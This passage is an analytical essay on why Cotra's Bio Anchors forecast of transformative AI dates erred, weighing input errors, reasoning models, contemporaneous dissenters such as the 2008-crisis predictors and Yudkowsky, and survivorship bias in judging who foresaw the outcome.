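A full test needs to consider Cotra's limits on how far algorithms could improve, which Epoch AI notes varied by anchor. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was about a thousandfold improvement. Algorithms improving by a factor of 1.3 a year would reach it in the late 2040s, but at a factor of three a year they would reach it in 2026. If the reviewer changes the growth rate and keeps the limit, the hand calculation gives 2034 instead of 2032. Keeping the limit or not is defensible, but the reviewer should say which they chose, because a limit that hardly mattered at the old rate becomes important at the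 new one.

Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's full model, and according to Astral Codex Ten it then gave a date of 2030, which "matches the current vibes". The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, so the substitution test proper accounts for roughly half of the change. Crox also cut the computation that full automation would require from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems at the end of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Nobody has observed how much computation full automation requires, so this second change replaces one judgement with another.

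The result can also be compared only with current forecasts, because the right answer is not known. Some current forecasters use similar models and the same Epoch data, so their forecasts would agree with the corrected model to some extent even if both were wrong. The test does show that the old model's structure, given better growth rates, would have produced a much earlier date.

### How much each input contributed

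The shares in the table are ratios of logarithms. Effective compute is the product of its parts, so their growth rates add, as Open Philanthropy notes in its account of Davidson's model. Algorithms contribute ln(3.0/1.3), or 0.84, to a total gap of ln(10.7/2.4), or 1.51, so their share is 55%.

The number of years attributed to each mistake depends on the order in which the reviewer corrects them. In the hand calculation, correcting only the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by nearly ten years. If everything else has already been corrected, the same change moves it by less than four, because the gap is closing quickly anyway. A critic can therefore make the algorithmic error look larger by correcting it first, or a defender can make it look smaller by correcting it last. The logarithmic shares don't depend on the order, although years would be a more natural measure.

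They do depend on how the reviewer defines the inputs, which makes the 27% for run length doubtful. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson ignored that companies were training their models for longer. But Cotra forecast what a company would spend on computation for one training run, and she based her price on renting a chip by the hour. Renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, so her spending figure already includes longer runs. In the comparison, spending means investment in chips and data centres, which doesn't rise when a company uses its chips for longer, so run length has to be a separate input.

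The two rows belong together on Cotra's definition. Spending on the largest run grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year (1.7 × 1.5), whereas her figure was 1.4, and this difference accounts for 40% of the gap. She had included this input but gave a low figure for it. The algorithmic share stays at 55%.

More seriously, the table compares different periods. Cotra's 1.4 is her rate for the years after 2025, while Epoch's data mostly come from before then. For 2020 to 2025 she forecast a much faster rise. Hadshar quotes her as saying that reaching a billion dollars by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, or roughly quadruple each year.

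| Input, 2020–2025 | Cotra | Epoch AI | Effect on her forecast over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 | 2.6 | About 9 times too high |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | About 1.4 times too low |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | About 65 times too low |
| Effective compute | 6.8 | 10.7 | About 10 times too low |

For these years, the algorithmic error is larger than the whole gap, and an error in the opposite direction partly offsets it. The fourfold rate is based on a cost of about $1 million for the largest run in 2020. Cotra guessed that some unpublished runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million, but even from $8 million, spending would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year to reach $1 billion.

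The 2020–2025 figures show that Cotra forecast those years better than the first table suggests. The first table shows that her date was so late because her slow growth rates after 2025 compound over decades. That table is evidence of a mistake only if the fast growth of 2020–2025 continues, and we don't yet know whether it will for spending and run length.

Epoch's measurements are uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI model gave a range of 26% to 151% a year for the growth of spending on large training runs from 2015 to 2022. If the combined spending row used those limits, algorithmic progress would explain between 56% and slightly over 100% of the gap in the first table. It would be the largest single cause throughout that range, so that conclusion is safer than any exact percentage.

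### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each once it matched AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 drew many researchers to deep learning. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six, the computation needed fell by half every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

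Cotra also had evidence that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Her other source was a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which covered six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine the study in detail and relied on a colleague, who thought its results implied halving times between 13 and 36 months.

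Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years, for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Many researchers can work directly on image classification because it is a narrow problem with a clear score. No transformative model existed for them to work on, so progress would have to come indirectly from work on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

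Cotra's adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 explains only about 31% of the error, measured as the distance on a log scale between her rate and Epoch's 3.0. The other 69% was there before she adjusted anything. In the hand calculation, using Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged would have moved the date from 2044 to 2040. Even the fastest figure in her evidence, the 13-month halving, equals only 1.9 times a year.

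Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic trends than on any other main part of the model. However, in a passage that Hadshar quotes, she named the price of hardware as the input "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. Her rate for hardware turned out to be the most accurate of the four in the first table, so a reader who used her warnings to decide what to check might well have checked the wrong input first.

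### Whether faster progress was measurable in 2020

If algorithms were already improving about threefold a year before 2020, Cotra's error was a misestimate. If they sped up afterwards, it was at least partly structural change. The image-classifier result of 1.7 and the figure of 3.0 measure different things, so the large gap between them suggests a speed-up but doesn't establish one.

Hernandez and Brown kept the target fixed at AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 this was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Small-scale tests will also miss much of the benefit of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, because it beats older designs in large networks but not in small ones.

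Some evidence of faster progress existed in 2020, partly in the paper Cotra was using, where Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at other tasks. In translation between English and French, a transformer surpassed a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, or almost four times less each year. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor from one year earlier with about eight times less computation.

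These comparisons deserve less weight than the image-classifier trend. Each involves only two systems over a short period, and the later system was a famous breakthrough, which makes the rate look faster than it would over a longer one. A forecaster would have been rash to replace 1.7 with 4. But people had already measured rates of three or more, so a stated range for this input could reasonably have included them. The comparisons also count against a purely structural explanation, because progress on some harder tasks was already that fast.

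With more time, a forecaster could have repeated the exercise for language models by choosing a level of performance from a few years earlier and estimating how much computation successive systems had needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown had just used this method. Judging whether Cotra was careful enough includes deciding whether it was reasonable to expect her to do this work, given what else she had to estimate.

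The problem remained in the 2022 tournament. Hadshar shows that its question about algorithmic progress was how much more efficiently networks would reach AlexNet's performance by 2024 and 2030. A participant could have answered that perfectly and still been wrong about the quantity that mattered for Bio Anchors.

Later estimates have mostly confirmed that Cotra's rate was too low, but the true rate is still uncertain. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI still used a figure of about three, saying models become three times cheaper to develop each year because of new training techniques and better data. If the real figure were six, algorithms would account for 69% of the gap in the first table instead of 55%. If it were two, algorithms would account for 39%, and spending and run length together for 54%.

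### When an input changes after the forecast

The substitution test shows which input was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster misread that input or whether it changed later. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 correctly found that spending was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and investors then became excited about chatbots and pushed the factor to 2.6. Putting 2.6 into the old model would fix the forecast, just as it would if the forecaster's original estimate had been careless.

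For each input, the reviewer therefore needs the rate the forecaster assumed, the actual rate before the forecast and the actual rate afterwards. For algorithmic progress, the rate before the forecast is in dispute. If it was 3.0, the whole error is misestimation, but if it was 1.7, about 69% of the error on a log scale comes from a later change. The evidence from translation and Go suggests the rate was closer to 3.0, but there is too little of it to estimate what percentage of the error was misestimation.

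Cotra's starting price for computation shows how several kinds of error can end up in one number. In comments from 2022 that Hadshar quotes, Cotra gave three reasons why it had been too high:

- She had priced the V100, a chip released in 2018. Its successor, the A100, did two to three times as much per dollar, but it came out in late 2020, almost immediately after her report.
- She had used a rental price of about a dollar an hour, while large companies were paying two to three times less.
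- She had assumed that developers used about a third of a chip's theoretical speed. That was accurate at the time, but they later got closer to half.

The discount for large buyers is the best candidate for modeller error, since someone in the industry could probably have told Cotra about it. The third item is a change that came after the forecast. The new chip falls in between, because she could not have measured its price but could have expected a successor. Together the three made computation look between six and 14 times too expensive. A tenfold error of this kind shifts the forecast by less than three years at her growth rate, because it doesn't compound.

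Inputs can also change again after the review. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 (90% range 1.3 to 1.5). But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On the recent trend, companies would reach that limit around 2027, and physical computation would then grow more slowly unless they compensated by buying more chips. A reviewer who projects Epoch's 10.7 into the 2030s assumes that recent growth will continue, the same kind of assumption that caused trouble in 2020. In the hand calculation, ending the growth in run length in 2027 delays the date by only about a year, because the other inputs continue as before.

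### Whether reasoning models changed the structure

In late 2024, AI companies began releasing reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before answering. These models can use much more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Bio Anchors has no input for the computation used to answer questions, because it counts only the computation used to train a model.

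In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that the trend in AI time horizons bent in 2024. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. He doesn't think the bend was the sort of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted, or that it explains much of the miss. Cotra's model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, and he thinks the gain from reasoning models is probably too small to show up on that scale.

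Critics of his review think he has underrated the change. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If abilities kept rising quickly without the usual increase in training computation, then the relationship between the two, on which Bio Anchors depends, had changed. Epoch AI (2026), a report on the group's work in 2025, provides some support for this. It says that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating, with help from reasoning models.

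Alexander's defenders reply that the gains may be hard to extend. A developer pays for training once but pays for extra reasoning on every question, and on long tasks the bill can exceed the cost of hiring a person. The training that teaches models to reason had also started from almost nothing, so it could grow very fast for a while. According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain that growth for at most one or two years before running short of computing capacity.

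In terms of the algebra, the two sides disagree about whether 2024 brought a one-time jump or a higher average growth rate. A tenfold jump would make the date in the hand calculation less than three years earlier at Cotra's growth rate and one year earlier at Epoch's. A lasting increase in growth would compound, and could matter as much as the algorithmic error. Acceleration during 2025 is compatible with both views, because a jump that takes a year or two looks like faster growth while it is happening.

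Reasoning models are unlikely to be the main cause of the miss, because Cotra had already moved her median ten years closer in 2022, two years before these models appeared. Algorithms had been improving faster than she assumed throughout the period. Reasoning models may explain why forecasts moved again after 2024.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Epoch AI defines software progress by how much less training computation a model needs to reach a given ability. If training a model to reason lets it do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶, that counts as a tenfold algorithmic gain. On this definition, reasoning models represent faster growth in an input that Bio Anchors already had. Someone who thinks of algorithmic progress as gradual improvements to a fixed method would instead see training models to reason as a new method, and so a structural change.

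A reviewer can reasonably treat reasoning models as part of the algorithmic growth rate or as a structural change, but has to choose one before deciding how much of a miss to attribute to modeller error and how much to structural change. Including them in both would count the same gain twice.

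## Finding the disagreement that existed at the time

Modeller error more plausibly explains a miss if someone looked at the evidence before the outcome and disagreed with the forecast. Reviewers therefore search for contemporaneous dissent, meaning a conflicting forecast or an objection recorded before the outcome. The 2008 financial crisis is a useful example because an economist who searched for dissenters published the rules he used.

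### What an old objection can prove

In December 2006, *USA Today* reported that a handful of economists expected a housing-led recession the next year, although the optimists far outnumbered them. Once the financial crisis had begun, senior officials said that nobody had predicted it. Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in December 2008 that he knew of no one who had. Bezemer (2009) collected such remarks in *No One Saw This Coming* and looked for exceptions, which were not hard to find.

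One genuine prediction refutes "nobody predicted it" and proves that someone working at the time could reach a different conclusion from the usual one. But that conclusion may not have been justified, because people also reach true conclusions by guessing or by being gloomy about everything. Bezemer compares such people to a stopped clock, and points out that with enough commentators a searcher can find any prediction at any date.

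How much a dissenting prediction matters depends on how many people were making predictions. If thousands of people write about AI, some will predict rapid progress whether or not the evidence supports it, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from finding one who did. But if only ten people had studied a question closely and four of them independently disagreed with the forecaster, their disagreement would be worth taking seriously.

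A lack of recorded disagreement is also weak evidence of consensus when few people had the chance to disagree. Only five or six AI specialists answered the 2022 tournament's questions about Cotra's inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. If one in five informed people would have disagreed with her, a panel of five would still include no dissenter 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

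A larger group may stay silent because its members see risks in speaking publicly. The Australian economist Steve Keen, who began warning of a crisis in December 2005, wrote that going so public was a risk for an academic. In AI, some people kept quiet for strategic reasons. One person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, because they feared convincing people that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If 20 specialists out of 100 hold a view and each has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that none of them does is 36% (0.95²⁰). Silence from the hundred would then be no more informative than silence from the panel of five.

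### Twelve people who warned of the 2008 crisis

Bezemer admitted a prediction only if it met four conditions:

- The analyst gave some account of how they had reached it.
- The analyst went beyond a fall in house prices and explained how it would lead to a recession. John Talbott, a former Goldman Sachs banker who published a book in January 2006 called *Sell Now!*, failed this test because he only hinted at the wider effects.
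- The analyst had made the prediction personally and in public. Somebody else's word for it was not enough.
- The prediction had some timing attached. This excluded the economist Raghuram Rajan, whose 2005 paper warned about perverse incentives in deregulated financial markets without indicating when trouble might come.

Twelve analysts passed, including professors, investors and a graduate student. Wynne Godley, who modelled the economy through the debts that households, firms and governments owe one another, wrote in 2006 that even a small slowdown in household borrowing would bring a "sustained growth recession" before 2010. Fred Harrison, who believed property markets follow an 18-year cycle, predicted that the British market would turn at the end of 2007 or early 2008, and prices there began to collapse in November 2007. Dean Baker forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7%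 in 2007. It grew by about 2%, but a recession began that December.

The list is good evidence against the claim that nobody saw the crisis coming, but Bezemer was lenient about timing. Kurt Richebächer qualified with a 2001 warning that the housing bubble would burst in "the foreseeable future", and Robert Shiller with a "possible recession sooner than most of us expected". Neither warning is much more precise than Rajan's paper. Requiring a year would have shortened the list, and requiring a probability might have emptied it, since none of the predictions in Bezemer's summary includes one.

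Bezemer also thought it significant that the twelve shared a concern with debt, because lucky guessers would have little theory in common. That shared concern doesn't establish that they were right for the right reasons. His search also doesn't show how often similar warnings had failed, because he was looking for people who turned out to be right.

### Adapting the rules to AI forecasts

Bezemer's rules need only small changes for a forecast like Bio Anchors. A critic should give a reason for preferring a different value for an input and explain how that value would change the predicted date of transformative AI, just as Bezemer's analysts had to connect house prices to a recession. The critic should also make the objection in a dated public document and specify the timing, either as a value for a particular year or as a rate of growth, preferably with a probability.

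Judging AI forecasts requires a fifth rule, that the dissent must concern the same quantity. Cotra's worst error was about how fast the computation needed for a given performance would fall, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may not have disagreed with her about it. Their answers implied that it would halve every 1.6 years, whereas her figures ranged from two years to three and a half. But their question was about image classification, and she had lengthened her halving times to allow for slower progress on transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* estimates that adjustment at a factor of about 1.7, which would turn the superforecasters' 1.6 years into 2.7, well within her range.

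Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, comes closer to meeting all five rules. He praised Cotra's report as the best work on AI timelines and kept its framework, but argued that she had greatly overestimated the computation a transformative model would need. In 2025 he recalled working through her spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of around 2030. That number is weakly documented because it rests on his memory. But he had set out his case for timelines of under ten years in a 2021 document and had published posts on parts of the argument, so a reviewer can establish the direction and rough size of the disagreement from what he wrote at the time.

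### What the largest training run would cost

Other dissenters thought Cotra expected too much spending. She forecast in 2020 that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, the tournament asked how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' medians were reportedly $35 million, $100 million and $300 million.

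*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* confirms the first figure. It also reports that the forecasts implied a doubling every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, which would take $35 million to almost exactly $300 million. The 2030 figure is harder to check. The tournament's full report groups the arguments for "lower" forecasts, with cutoffs of $40 million for 2024 and $110 million for 2030. The 2024 cutoff is just above the known median for that year, so a 2030 median of about $100 million is plausible.

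The actual costs are estimates, because companies rarely publish them. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which probably finished training in September 2024, Epoch AI gives a range for each of three quantities: 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the middle of each range (on a log scale) gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = about $390 million

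The limits of the three ranges are the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the three quantities are independent and roughly lognormal, the cost has an 80% range of about $200 million to $750 million. Even combining the three lowest figures gives $130 million, nearly four times what the superforecasters expected.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. It reached that figure both from the price of renting the chips and from the cost of owning and powering them. Both methods start from the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which relies on xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure.

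| Forecast | For | Amount | Costliest run with an estimate here | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | About 2 times too high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | About 11 times too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | End of 2030 | About $100 million | Costs passed this level by 2024 | At least 5 times too low, if the Grok 4 figure is right |

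Cotra was therefore much closer, although she made her forecast two years earlier and for a later date. The billion-dollar run she forecast may also arrive only a little late. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% range 2.0 to 2.9), a trend that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data, in *The price of the frontier*, still showed the costliest run in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

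These comparisons depend on counting only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers first pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion in total on R&D compute in 2024, about thirteen times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Cotra's $1 billion forecast would look far too low against that total, but it was too high for the final training run, which is what she was forecasting.

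The superforecasters' dissent looked better in 2022 than it does now. Cotra had thought it quite likely that a training run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. The tournament's participants saw that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that training data might run short. Cotra herself wrote in 2022 that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely after technology shares fell. GPT-4, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost about $40 million to train, probably passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure while the tournament was still running, but OpenAI didn't release it until 2023.

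Private information doesn't fully excuse the miss, though. Microsoft had publicly invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly about half of it in computation, and GPT-3 had since encouraged developers to build larger models. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to allow for a run costing several hundred million dollars by 2030. Yet the upper end of the superforecasters' range, the median of their 95th percentiles, was only about $70 million for 2024 and less than twice that for 2030.

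The tournament's forecasters also disagreed more at first than their final figures show. Experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, but after discussion the experts lowered their forecasts, making them less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. A reviewer looking for dissent should therefore read the first-round forecasts as well as the final ones.

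Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. So in the early 2020s, some informed people thought her date was decades too late, while others gave inputs that implied it was decades too early. Quoting only Kokotajlo makes the correct answer look easier to find than it was.

### The 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's timelines

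In 2025 Yudkowsky asked publicly whether Open Philanthropy, which had employed Cotra, had ever publicly promoted the views of people with shorter timelines or let them direct substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He believed its effective position had been a median of 30 years or more and a chance of catastrophe below 10%, and he wanted to know if insiders had evidence against this.

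Much of the evidence on both sides came from memory. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's views. Open Philanthropy's defenders recalled that many staff expected powerful AI sooner, and that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk. Both recollections could be accurate. A funder can have a median forecast of 2050 for powerful AI and still spend most of its money preparing for 2035, if it thinks money would help most there.

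Hindsight bias makes memories of past disagreement hard to use, especially when people are defending or criticising a past decision. The dispute over the timing of Davidson's model was easier to investigate. The model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, came out about two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines were respectable. An engineer on the project replied that the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features and responding to reviewers. A dated copy of that spreadsheet would be far better evidence than anyone's recollection, though it would show only that the dissent existed inside the organisation, not that an outsider could have known about it.

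Yudkowsky said that tolerating dissent would not count as an answer, because he wanted to know who had controlled the money. That standard is reasonable for judging an organisation but too strict for judging whether an outcome was foreseeable, since even an ignored junior employee's dissent could show that the evidence allowed another conclusion.

He also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy had offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. According to Yudkowsky, all the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and the organisation later moved in the opposite direction. If so, the winning essays are a poor sample of the dissent at the time, because judges chose them. The results alone don't show that the judges were biased. If 80% of good entries had argued for longer timelines or lower risk, impartial judges awarding six prizes would have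 given all six to that side about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 26%). A reviewer would need to read the losing entries and ask who had decided not to enter.

Yudkowsky suspected similar pressure on the superforecasters, who might have sensed what sort of disagreement a funder wanted. His opponents answered that the superforecasters had predicted $35 million training runs when Open Philanthropy's own report said $1 billion, so they weren't repeating its views. He replied that funders may welcome criticism only if it makes them look too bold. The spending figures are equally consistent with his explanation and with the simpler one that most people underestimated AI progress. Steinhardt's forecasters made similar errors on AI benchmarks, apparently without Open Philanthropy's funding.

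### Whether Yudkowsky made a forecast

Yudkowsky's objection to Bio Anchors, published in December 2021, easily passes three of Bezemer's rules, because it was public, gave reasons, and connected them to the date of transformative AI. The rule on timing is harder to apply. He wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". In 2025 he summarised his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long.

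That is a forecast of direction, and it appears to have been correct, but it can add very little to a log score. Cotra's model gave about a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. If it arrived by then, a critic who gave 75% would gain log₂(0.75/0.46), or 0.7 bits, and one who gave 100% would gain only 1.1 bits. To gain more, a critic has to put a high probability on a shorter period.

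Some readers have tried to work out a more exact date from other things Yudkowsky wrote or bet on.

| When | Evidence | Date it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030 | About 2030 |
| December 2022 | A post saying that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten | 2028 or 2029 |
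| March 2023 | An essay describing a parent's grief that a young daughter won't get to grow up | Before about 2035 |
| Not stated | Bets at up to 40% on a prediction market that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 | After 2030 |

One reader used evidence like this to estimate a median of 2029, and another took Yudkowsky's kindergarten remark to mean late 2028. These dates are too uncertain to score. They concern human extinction, while Cotra was forecasting economic transformation. The odds in a bet on extinction also depend on how the parties arrange payment, since nobody can collect afterwards. Yudkowsky wrote the kindergarten post to calm excitement about ChatGPT, and in it he guessed that human-level AI would take "surprisingly long". He also wrote it two years after Cotra's report, so it can't show what he would have said in 2020.

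Only the Caplan bet is older than Bio Anchors, and other evidence from 2017 suggests longer timelines than the bet does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, reported that its researchers as a group gave medium-to-high probability to scenarios in which human-level AI didn't exist by 2035. It apparently never published their individual estimates.

Yudkowsky would probably reject this exercise, since he has long told people to stop trading AI timelines. He is entitled to say "I don't know", and a critic can show that a method is unsound without offering a better estimate. But if he gave no date, a reviewer can't credit him with one that other people put together for him.

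### How much the short-timeline critics gained

A friend of Cotra's roughly scored the critics as a group. Cotra had personally given a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2036, with perhaps 10 percentage points of that falling between 2025 and 2036. The friend guessed that some critics might have given that period 40%. If transformative AI arrives in that period, those critics will be ahead of Cotra by two bits.

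Cotra's figure in this comparison is fairly secure. Her model gave 7.7% by 2030 and 17.4% by 2036, which leaves 9.7% between those years. These were probabilities that training a transformative model would be affordable, which might happen some time before anyone built one. The 40% is a guess about what unnamed people would have said. Some of them may also have expected transformative AI before 2025, and the probability they placed on those earlier years counts against them.

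A critic who committed to an earlier date can score higher. Someone with a 2030 median gave 50% to an arrival by 2030, while Cotra's model gave 7.7%. If it happens, the critic will beat the model by log₂(0.5/0.077), or 2.7 bits. If it doesn't, the critic will lose by 0.9 bits. Two or three bits are useful evidence, but much less than you might expect from medians of 2030 and 2050, because both distributions were wide and overlapped a good deal.

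Cotra's later views give a rough check on the size of that gap. She more recently estimated a 25% chance that a milestone somewhat weaker than transformative AI would arrive by 2028, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% and 10%. The newer figures are about five times as high, a difference of 2.3 bits, so by this measure she came to disagree with her old model about as much as the imagined critics had.

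### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did state a probability in his disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, so at those figures Yudkowsky's forecast scored log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit better than Christiano's.

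Someone suggested that Yudkowsky deserved 2.8 bits, because a trader who bought at 12%, midway between Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%, and sold at 84% would have multiplied their money by seven. That would require staking everything on an event the buyer thought unlikely. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximises long-run growth, Yudkowsky would have bet 4.5% of his money at that price. He would have finished with 0.16/0.12, or 1.33 times what he started with, and Christiano, betting against him by the same rule, with 0.08/0.12, or 0.67 times. The ratio between these results is two, which is again one bit.

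We can infer little about Cotra from the result, because she was not part of the bet and was not forecasting performance in mathematics contests. Both men who made the bet also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

A reviewer should go back to the original record because later accounts can differ, as they do for the superforecasters' figure on the same question. In the 2025 argument, Yudkowsky referred to a 1% forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025. Another participant took this to mean the tournament and found that the superforecasters' 5th percentile was 2025, which implies about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2.3% for July 2025. Yudkowsky's 16% beats those three figures by 4.0, 1.7 and 2.8 bits respectively.

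## Why remembered dissenters look better than they were

People arguing about whether a miss was foreseeable tend to quote the dissenters whose predictions came true and rarely mention those who disagreed just as firmly and were wrong. This survivorship bias makes the successful dissenters and their arguments look better than they were.

### Fifty bold guesses

If fifty people each make an independent bold guess with a 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and on average 2.5 do. A reviewer who later searches the archives will therefore nearly always find a dated prediction of what happened, even if nobody in the group had any special insight.

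Guesses about AI are rarely independent, because the people making them read the same papers and talk to one another. If the fifty people split into ten groups of five, and everyone in a group makes the same guess, the chance of at least one correct guess falls to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But whenever a group is right, five people can claim the success.

Different guesses may also depend on the same event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress runs fast, and each of 50 guesses has a 32% chance of success if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Each guess still succeeds 5% of the time overall. The chance of at least one success is 67%, but when progress is fast, an average of sixteen people are right. Sixteen correct people seem far more impressive than one, but their success depended largely on the same event, which had a 10% chance of happening.

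A correct guess is still some evidence of skill. Suppose one of the fifty is an expert with a 50% chance of being right, while the other 49 have a 5% chance each. On average, the expert makes 0.5 correct guesses and the others make 2.45 between them, so a person who turns out to be right has a 17% chance of being the expert. After two correct guesses, that chance is 67%. But if there is only one expert among 500 people, it is 17% after two correct guesses. A reviewer can't tell from an old memo how many other people were guessing.

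### How overreaction produces famous hits

Management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that successful dissenters may be worse at forecasting than everyone else. If luck alone explained their success, they would be about as good.

They argue that a forecaster who sees a promising but unreliable signal, such as one good product demonstration, should move the forecast only part of the way from the usual outcome towards the one the signal suggests. Careful forecasters therefore almost never predict extreme events. People who take such signals at face value predict them often, and occasionally one happens. Most of those who predicted it will then be people who overreact to weak evidence.

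A made-up example puts numbers on this. Let y be the outcome, measured so that it averages zero with a standard deviation of one. An outcome above 2 counts as extreme and happens 2.3% of the time. Forecasters see only a signal,

s = y + noise

where the noise has a variance of 3. Only a quarter of the signal's variance comes from the outcome, so the best forecast is s/4. A careful forecaster will predict an extreme outcome only when s is above 8, but an overreactor who simply forecasts s will do so whenever s is above 2. The table adds an informed forecaster, whose signal has a noise variance of one-third and who also weights it correctly.

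| Forecaster | Average squared error | Share of extreme outcomes predicted | Share of extreme predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weak signal | 0.75 | Under 0.1% | 55% |
| Overreacting, weak signal | 3.00 | 58% | 8% |
| Informed, strong signal | 0.25 | 32% | 69% |

The overreactor catches more than half of the extreme outcomes but has four times the careful forecaster's squared error. Ignoring the signal and always predicting zero would be better, with a squared error of 1. If everyone's signal is weak, nearly anyone who predicted an extreme outcome was overreacting.

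Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that professional forecasters of economic and financial variables typically overreact to their own news, but that the consensus forecast underreacts to the news forecasters receive on average. A dissenter can therefore overreact even when the consensus has moved too little, so showing that a dissenter overreacted doesn't show that the majority was right.

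### The Wall Street Journal's forecasters

Denrell and Fang tested their argument with two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of professional forecasters' predictions of interest rates and inflation. In the experiments, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, according to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. In the survey, the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall accuracy. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

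Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who expected high inflation, and attributed this forecast to a visit to a California company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

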